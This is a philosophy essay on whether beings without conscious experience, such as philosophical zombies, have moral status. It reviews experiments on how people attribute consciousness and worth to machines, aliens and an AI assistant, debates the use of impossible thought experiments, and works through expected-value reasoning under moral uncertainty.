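*Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (Shepherd, 2014) came closest of the older studies to a philosopher's zombie case. Shepherd asked 179 adults to imagine humanoid machines that look, talk and act just like humans but have computers instead of brains. Half the stories described the machines as conscious, while the others said they felt no pain, even when they said "Ouch!", experienced no emotions and did not consciously deliberate. One of the machines, Sal, then notices a wallet that a man has left in a coffee shop and either returns or steals it.

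Agreement that Sal acted of his own free will averaged 4.98 on a scale from 1 to 6 when he was conscious and 2.97 when he wasn't. Whether he returned the wallet or stole it made no difference. Most people who read about the non-conscious Sal also found him conceivable, with 68 of 94 agreeing that it made sense to suppose he behaved just like a human without being conscious. However, he is only a behavioural duplicate, so we can learn little about physical zombies from their answers.

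Shepherd measured judgements of free will and responsibility, not moral status, and a baby matters a great deal even though it isn't responsible for anything it does. Still, the results bear on intuitions about zombies' moral status, because answers about whether Sal was in control and whether he decided to take the wallet followed the same pattern. Without experience, Sal no longer seemed to be deciding anything, although he had noticed the wallet and walked over to pick it up. The story may have encouraged this judgement by saying that Sal didn't consciously deliberate. If readers also assume that a zombie doesn't decide anything, they are judging a creature that lacks choice as well as experience.

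People also reason in the other direction, from agency to experience. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, described a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human. Participants read either that its inner workings were deterministic, so that the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour, or that the same inputs could lead to different behaviour. Average agreement that the machine was probably conscious was 2.5 out of 7 in the deterministic case and 4.2 in the other. Two further studies found the same effect, and the second of them suggested that determinism lowered belief in consciousness partly by making the machine seem less of an agent.

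This makes it difficult to vary one feature in a story without changing the other. Saying that a zombie lacks experience also weakens readers' belief in its agency, and describing its choices in detail may lead them to attribute some experience to it.

### Aliens in a fire

Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, tested whether people infer consciousness from behaviour and then use it to decide whom to save. Across three experiments, 652 adults read about pairs of almost identical imaginary alien species. In one pair, both species could see, but only one could tell apart very similar shades of red. A fire then trapped a group of each species, and participants could save only one group. Afterwards they rated how conscious each species was.

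One group in danger always consisted of ten aliens with the extra feature. If a participant saved them, the next participant saw one more alien in the other group, and if not, one fewer. After enough people had answered, the size of the other group fluctuated around the point where the two groups seemed equally worth saving. The second experiment, with 212 participants, gave these figures.

| What set the ten aliens apart | How many of the other species seemed equal to them |
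|---|---|
| They can tell apart very similar shades of red | 16.2 |
| They can link a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| They wipe dirt off their foreheads when they see it in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Their DNA has the same building blocks as ours | 12.2 |
| Their eyes are side by side, not one above the other | 11.1 |
| Their blood is red, not yellow | 10.9 |
| They have two arm-like limbs, not five | 10.1 |
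| They hide when caught stealing | 9.7 |

The more a feature raised ratings of consciousness, the more it generally raised the value people placed on the aliens' lives. The correlation was 0.99 without the mirror and the hiding, though this left only six features, and 0.73 with them included. A preregistered repeat with 390 people produced much the same pattern.

The aliens seemed more conscious when they wiped off the dirt or hid, but not much more worth saving. Mazor and colleagues point out that this is surprising if moral worth depends on self-awareness, as philosophers in Kant's tradition have thought. The hiding result may have a simpler explanation, since a thief who hides can seem sly, and people care less about creatures they think badly of.

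People may save the aliens with sharper colour vision because they imagine a richer experience of red, or because they think that abilities matter in themselves, as Levy's functional view allows. A zombie could sort the same shades just as finely without experiencing them. Participants also chose whom to save before rating consciousness, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

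In a further experiment by Mazor and colleagues, the fire threatened eleven green-blooded aliens, ten yellow-blooded ones and ten red-blooded. Half of the 502 participants read that all three species had blood of the same temperature. The other half read that all three were equally conscious and experienced the world in exactly the same way. If people prefer red blood only because it suggests consciousness, the preference should have disappeared in the second group.

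Of the 251 people in one group, 29 saved the red-blooded aliens, 4 saved the yellow-blooded ones, and 218 saved the largest group of aliens. The 29 gave up an extra life for aliens whose blood looked like ours. They may have cared about biological similarity for its own sake, or they may not have fully believed that the aliens were equally conscious.

If some people value human-like biology even when consciousness is equal, they may sacrifice Chalmers's silicon zombies partly because they are made of silicon, and not only because they lack consciousness. Most participants ignored blood colour, so the effect is probably small, but silicon differs much more from human biology than yellow blood does.

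### An assistant with goals and no feelings

The closest thing so far to a direct test of Hilda's case involves an artificial assistant called Corion. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults. The last two, with 741 and 1,451 participants, varied autonomy and sentience independently, so some people read about an assistant that set its own goals but felt nothing.

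The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time, and one day it gave up its calculations and read about wind and heat instead. The sentient Corion enjoyed a cool breeze and stayed content for hours, while the non-sentient one had no moods, emotions or senses. Every participant then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Afterwards, they rated several statements, including that robots and AIs deserve respect and that damaging them without their consent is wrong.

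In both experiments, people gave the least moral consideration when Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient. Making it autonomous raised their ratings even when they had read that it felt nothing. In the larger experiment, autonomy and sentience each accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in how people thought AIs should be treated. Pauketat and colleagues had expected a Corion with both capacities to get the most consideration, but the larger experiment didn't support that prediction.

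These results favour critics of the zombie verdict, because people seemed to give some weight to goals without feelings. But autonomy also made Corion seem more sentient, raising sentience ratings by about 30 points out of 100 in the first experiment, which didn't mention sentience. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when the description stated whether Corion was sentient. Some participants may therefore have been kinder to the autonomous Corion because they suspected that it felt something. The data are public, so researchers could check whether autonomy still made a difference among people who rated Corion's sentience at zero.

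Corion is also a poor stand-in for a zombie, because without sentience it couldn't perceive anything, whereas a zombie can find its way around. The moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, so the answers show how one example changed people's attitudes to a whole category. A participant could have thought it wrong to erase Corion and still given AIs in general a low rating.

### When readers don't take in the stipulation

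A plain statement that something has no feelings can convince people. In the second Corion experiment, people who read that the assistant wasn't sentient rated its sentience 6 out of 100 on average. But most people already doubt that software feels anything, and Corion did little to suggest otherwise. People would have much more reason to doubt the same statement about someone who weeps at funerals.

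In another of Shepherd's experiments, people read about Jim, who has no conscious awareness of anything on his right side and punches a man standing there. Of 99 participants, 40 said that Jim was aware that he was punching the man. This doesn't strictly contradict the story, since Jim could feel his fist moving without seeing the man, but Shepherd had meant to describe a punch without awareness. Those 40 people also rated Jim's free will higher, at an average of 4.7 out of 6, compared with 3.9 among the others. Their belief that Jim was aware may have affected how they judged what he did.

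The vocabulary used to describe zombies also causes problems. Like Sytsma and Snater, Reuter argues in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* that people don't ordinarily use "conscious" to talk about experience. Saying that a zombie feels no pain may not solve the problem. In a study by Reuter and Justin Sytsma, participants considered a badly injured soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over. About 70% said that during the battle he has pain but doesn't feel it. Someone who thinks of pain this way could accept that a zombie with a burnt hand feels no pain and still believe that it has pain.

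These findings bear on the debunking explanation of the zombie verdict, but they don't support only one side. If readers still attribute some experience to a zombie because it behaves like us, they will be too reluctant to sacrifice it. Those who sacrifice five zombies anyway may then be even more convinced of the verdict than their answers suggest, and hesitation over the planet of zombies may come from a lingering belief that somebody there can suffer. Defenders of the verdict can use this to explain away sympathy for zombies, much as Kriegel does when he says that we project feelings onto Kagan's robots.

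On the other hand, readers who accept that the zombie has no experience may stop thinking of it as deciding or wanting anything, as Shepherd's participants seem to have done with Sal. If so, they will be too willing to sacrifice it, and critics can explain away their verdict as a response to missing agency. One reader could make both mistakes, imagining the zombie with a little more experience and less agency than the thought experiment stipulates. The existing experiments don't show which mistake is larger.

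### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have independently varied a duplicate's label, the amount of detail about its preferences, and whether it has experiences, and then asked whether killing the duplicate would be wrong. The farm track story would suit such an experiment, with a physical copy of a human being in the driver's way. The copy would be called "a zombie" for half the participants and Hilda for the others. Half would learn only that it behaves like the original, while the rest would also learn about the boat, the brother and the promise. Half would read that it sees, feels and enjoys things as we do, and half that it never experiences anything. Using every combination of these differences would give eight versions of the story.

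Participants would say how wrong it would be to drive on. They would also rate how much the copy feels, how intelligent it is, whether it really wants anything and how dangerous it seems. Half should give these ratings before the moral judgement and half afterwards, to test whether people adjust their beliefs about the copy to fit their verdicts. The copy should have an ordinary human body in every version, because of the aliens with red blood.

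| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The boat and the brother make killing the unfeeling copy seem more wrong, without raising ratings of its experience | People think that preferences matter without experience |
| The boat and the brother make killing it seem more wrong only among people who also come to think it feels something | Sympathy for the zombie comes from projecting feelings onto it |
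| Experience makes a large difference even when people think both copies are equally intelligent and want things equally | The verdict responds to experience, as its defenders believe |

The study would need about 2,900 participants if each of its eight groups were as large as those in the biggest Corion experiment, which had about 360 people each. Excluding participants who read that the copy has no experience and still say it does would ensure that everyone left was judging the right case. But people who can't believe that Hilda feels nothing may also be those most inclined to spare her, so excluding them could make the public seem harsher towards zombies than it is. The researchers should report the results with and without these participants.

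## What a disputed or impossible case can still show

Even a perfect experiment would show only what people think about zombies. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, just over half of the respondents chose an answer that implies zombies are impossible. If they are right, a reader may fairly ask why it matters what we would owe to a zombie.

### Judging something that could not exist

Philosophers disagree about how strange a useful example can be. *Unhinged Frames* (2016), an article on political theory, argues that far-fetched cases are relevant only if they are possible for us, here and now. Physical zombies fail that test on almost anyone's view. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, is more permissive. He imagines a machine that records the state of all his cells and builds a replica of him on Mars, which he considers "merely technically impossible", unlike floating iron, which is "deeply impossible".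 A silicon zombie might be only technically impossible, but if physicalism is true, a physical zombie is deeply impossible.

*Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* defends the use of even deeply impossible cases. One of its examples is Robert Nozick's utility monster, a creature that gets so much more happiness out of things than we do that utilitarians would have to give it everything we own. Even if somebody proved that no such creature could exist, the objection to utilitarianism would still stand, because the objection is that the theory treats the wrong thing as a reason to give everything away, which doesn't depend on the monster being possible.

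Impossible cases can also isolate what we care about. Wright (2018), in *Counter-Conceivability Again*, says he can vividly imagine finding out that he came from another planet and that the people he calls his parents only raised him. On Kripke's view this is impossible, because nobody could have had different biological origins. But we know it would still be wrong to torture Wright if he turned out to be from another planet, so his right not to be tortured doesn't depend on who his parents were. Defenders of the zombie verdict hope to learn about experience in the same way, by imagining it removed and seeing whether moral status changes.

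The main worry is that nothing constrains our judgements about impossible things. *Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* itself suggests inventing "deontology monsters", creatures morally obliged to lie or violate people's rights. With enough monsters we could refute any moral rule, which the article presents as good news for philosophers who doubt general moral principles. It looks more like a reason to distrust the monsters, because whoever invents one stipulates the moral verdict. A zombie story stipulates only that the zombie has no experience and leaves the verdict to the reader.

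Another worry is that, on one reading of "if", any statement that starts from an impossible condition is trivially true. If zombies are impossible, it would then be true both that they would matter if they existed and that they wouldn't. The article replies that philosophers don't reason like this. Theists who think that God exists necessarily still say that there would have been no universe without God, and they mean this as a substantial claim.

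Zombies raise a more specific problem for physicalists. We know what to hold fixed when we give Wright different parents. But if pain is a brain process, the description of a physical zombie keeps that process while removing the pain. This is like asking whether a glass of water without hydrogen would quench your thirst. You could say yes, because it's water, or no, because without hydrogen it can't be water, and nothing in the question favors either answer. Similarly, a physicalist who focuses on the missing pain will say that nothing bad happens when a zombie burns its hand, while one who focuses on the brain process will say that the burn is as bad as ours.

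Wright distinguishes conceiving of a situation in which something is false from conceiving of what it would be like if, impossibly, it turned out to be false. Somebody who doubts Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can imagine opening a journal and reading about the mistake, though there is no mistake to find. A physicalist can imagine zombies in much the same way, by imagining that dualism has turned out to be true. From her verdict about their moral status, she can learn what she thinks would matter in that case. She may learn that she cares about pain and not just about wincing. But if pain is a brain process, any physical duplicate of her would have what she cares about, so she can't use the verdict to deny a duplicate moral status.

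A ban on impossible cases would be simpler but not neutral. In *The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments*, Walsh examines the claim that nobody is harmed by being born later, because a child born later would have been a different person. Walsh argues that people can keep this claim only by refusing to admit certain bizarre cases. In the dispute about zombies, a ban would deprive defenders of the physical zombie and critics of the original Hilda, leaving both sides with near-duplicates of the kind that Chalmers allows.

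### Donald's insults and Zed's apology

A case can be admissible and still persuade nobody. A defender says that Hilda's hopes don't matter because she feels nothing, while a critic says they matter because they are hopes. Both describe her accurately, but each relies on a principle that the other rejects.

Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, finds this pattern in a neighbouring debate about what it takes to be morally responsible. In a 2014 book, Levy argued roughly as follows:

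1. Zombies have no experience.
2. Zombies can do everything that we can do, including deliberating and controlling themselves.
3. What we can do is enough to make us morally responsible.
4. So experience isn't necessary for moral responsibility.

Madva thinks that the second step begs the question against followers of the philosopher P. F. Strawson. They hold that a responsible person must be capable of resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes, and that these are partly feelings. A zombie can shout that it will never forgive you, but on this view it can't resent you, so there is something that we can do and it can't. Levy infers that experience doesn't matter because it makes no difference to what we can do. A Strawsonian infers that it must make a difference because it obviously matters. (Levy, as it happens, makes the same complaint of question-begging about his own opponents.)

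To support the Strawsonian side, Madva describes Zed, an ordinary man who has short spells in which he behaves normally but feels nothing. During one of them, he tearfully tells an old friend how deeply sorry he is. Many of us, in the friend's place, would feel cheated if we learned that he had felt nothing, and might want to have the conversation again.

Zed is in almost the same condition as Levy's Donald, whose experience also comes and goes. We hold Donald responsible for his racist remarks whether or not he is having experiences when he makes them. It is reasonable to react differently to the two men, because we want an apology to come from remorse, while a racist remark insults people whatever the speaker is feeling. Madva allows for this difference, since he suspects that whether a particular feeling matters depends on the action. So the examples teach us something that isn't circular,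 though it is more modest than either theory.

We learn less about moral status from such cases. Zed feels things for most of the week, and nobody thinks he stops mattering during the spells when he feels nothing. Madva says in passing that zombies would lack the moral status we recognise in much less intelligent beings, but allows in a footnote that beheading a zombie might be about as wrong as chopping down a tree. Madva offers the main claim as an intuition and admits that the Strawsonian side also depends on intuitions.

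Geoffrey Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, explains why it is hard to do better. (He isn't the Lee who defends the link between consciousness and well-being.) Suppose that consciousness is a complicated physical property. Introspection doesn't reveal its structure, so a scientist who had no experience but knew exactly how our brains worked would understand it better than we do. Suppose this scientist then compared us with unconscious aliens whose inner states perform the same functions by different means. Geoffrey Lee doubts that the scientist would find anything special about our inner states.

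His paper is mainly about whether consciousness marks a deep division in nature, and he mostly leaves its moral importance aside. But he remarks that we ordinarily think a zombie's pain isn't bad, because it is nothing like real pain. If the difference turned out to be shallow, we would have less reason to think that only real pain was bad.

Geoffrey Lee thinks the obvious reply, that this scientist has never had toothache, misses the point, because if physicalism is true, the scientist knows what toothache is and we don't. He also considers a story by Philip Pullman in which consciousness depends on a golden dust that is leaking out of the world. It would be perverse for the heroine to dismiss consciousness as only dust. Lee answers that we naturally read the dust as the cause of consciousness, not as consciousness itself, so the story presupposes dualism. Perhaps it does, but a defender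 can say that the heroine would be right to care about the dust either way.

Neither side can persuade the other at this point. Someone who reduces consciousness to something physical may question any belief about its importance that comes from imagining it from the inside. Geoffrey Lee therefore warns that a starting point that doesn't beg the question may be harder to find than it looks. His warning is about the debate over whether consciousness is reducible, and Madva extends it to the debate over its moral importance.

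A judgement that fails to persuade an opponent can still be good evidence for the person who makes it. It is circular only if she reached it by applying the principle she wants to support. If her reaction goes against her own theory, she clearly didn't reach it that way. Chalmers is sympathetic to the consciousness requirement but can't decide between the chicken and the planet of zombies. His hesitation is better evidence than a firm answer that someone else derived from her theory.

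### When careful judges disagree

Kagan and Kriegel react in opposite ways to the robot child, and both sound certain. Neither seems entitled to that confidence. If two thermometers of the same make hung side by side and read 15 and 25 degrees, you wouldn't trust one of them just because it was yours. Shepherd, who feels pulled in several directions by these cases, similarly thinks that when intuitions conflict and keep shifting, we should be less confident overall, look for debunking explanations, and give more weight to how much each view explains.

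The number of philosophers on each side is limited evidence about whether intuitions about zombies are reliable. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists at least eight authors or teams whose work questions the priority of sentience in accounts of moral status or of something close to it, such as personhood, but they don't all rely on cases like Hilda's. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini, for instance, argue that leading theories of well-being and of mental states together predict that some AI systems could have well-being without consciousness. That is a reason to doubt the consciousness requirement, but it has little bearing on whether people's reactions to zombies are reliable. The philosophers who accept the requirement, probably still the majority, don't all rely on zombies either.

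### How much a debunking explanation takes away

Disagreement also leads each side to look for the other's mistake. IAI's *When are intuitions a good guide to reality?* gives an example from another field. William Lane Craig argues that there can't be an actual infinity of things, because an infinite hotel could lose a guest and still have just as many guests. His critics reply that this seems impossible only because we are used to finite collections, where taking something away always leaves fewer.

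The critics have an advantage there because mathematicians have a well-developed theory of infinite collections, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of the moral worth of zombies. Ichikawa argues in *Explaining Away Intuitions* that explaining an intuition away is harder than philosophers sometimes realise, and that they have often exaggerated the importance of doing so.

Invented figures can illustrate what a debunking explanation can do. Suppose you think the consciousness requirement is as likely to be true as false, and that a careful reader has an 80% chance of judging that zombies don't matter if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Out of 200 equally likely possibilities, the requirement is true in 100. The reader judges that zombies don't matter in 80 of those and in 20 of the others. The requirement is therefore true in 80 of the 100 possibilities where the reader gives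 that verdict, so once you hear it, you should be 80% confident in the requirement.

Now suppose you learn that many readers are picturing the monster from the films, or a creature that can't really think. They would often say that the zombie doesn't matter morally even if the requirement were false, so you raise the chance of that verdict in that case from 20% to 60%. The verdict now occurs in 80 possibilities where the requirement is true and 60 where it is false, so the chance that the requirement is true, given the verdict, is 80 out of 140, or about 57%.

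Most of your evidence is gone, but the rest still slightly favours the requirement. If the verdict had been equally likely whether or not zombies matter, you would be back at your starting 50%. To get you below that, a critic would have to show that people are more likely to dismiss zombies if zombies matter than if they don't, an odd claim that nobody has argued for. The result also depends heavily on your starting point. Someone who began at 20% would rise to 50% on the original figures but only to 25% on the revised ones.

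A tendency to see minds where there are none makes sympathy for the zombie weaker evidence against the view that moral status requires consciousness.

| What the reader judges | Suspected bias | Chance of this judgement if the requirement is true | Chance if it is false | Your confidence in the requirement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The zombie doesn't matter | None | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The zombie doesn't matter | Film stereotypes or imagined missing functions | 80% | 60% | 57% |
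| The zombie matters | None | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| The zombie matters | Feelings projected onto the zombie | 60% | 80% | 43% |

On the unbiased figures, one careful judge on each side leaves you at exactly 50%. More judges help only if their errors are independent. If they are, ten readers who all dismissed the zombie would take you to about 95%, even on the revised figures. But the errors of readers who have all seen the same films probably aren't independent, so the tenth reader may add almost nothing to the first.

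### Acting before the question is settled

A driver has to act even if she is only 57% sure. Chalmers is somewhat inclined to think that zombies don't matter because they aren't conscious, but he isn't sure enough to risk "a huge moral disaster", so he would still kill a chicken to save them. On his view, if there is even one chance in a thousand that a zombie counts for as much as a chicken, it is reasonable to let one chicken die to save a thousand zombies. If we multiply the number of zombies by the chance that they matter, that choice is a tie, so a slightly higher chance or one more zombie would favour the zombies. For a planet of eight billion zombies, the same chance is worth eight million chickens.

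The same arithmetic can count against the more popular verdict about one human and five zombies. Suppose zombies matter as much as we do if the requirement is false. A driver who is 80% sure of the requirement should then be indifferent, because a 20% chance of five full lives is worth one. If a debunking explanation lowers her confidence to 57%, the five zombies are worth slightly more than two humans in expectation, and she should save them even though she still thinks they probably don't matter. But zombies could count for much less than we do even if the requirement is false. If each would then count for a tenth of a human, the five are worth about a fifth of a human at 57% confidence, and she should save the human.

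The driver on the farm track has a much easier decision. Few of us would drive over a heap of blankets to save an hour if there were a one-in-a-hundred chance that somebody was asleep underneath. Our doubt about the blankets is factual and our doubt about Hilda is moral, but both seem to call for caution if we are worried about doing something terrible to someone.

A more serious objection is that tiny chances and huge numbers can justify nearly anything. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that each blade of grass on a lawn of ten million mattered as much as a chicken, mowing the lawn would be as bad as killing ten chickens. Chalmers's reasoning therefore depends on whether the chance he assigns is reasonable. But one in a thousand seems, if anything, too low for zombies, since many careful philosophers think that something without experience could matter, whereas hardly anyone thinks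 that a blade of grass matters as much as a chicken.

Shepherd thinks that progress in AI may bring us into contact with beings that resemble Vulcans or, for all we know, zombies. Chalmers thinks that AI systems might perceive and think consciously before they can feel pleasure or pain, in which case people who require feeling for moral status would treat them as tools. We can't stipulate that a real machine has no experience, so we could be wrong about whether it is conscious and about whether it must be conscious to matter morally. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that an imagined system called Antony deserves moral consideration both because it is plausible enough that it will be capable of consciousness and because it is plausible enough that it would matter without being conscious.
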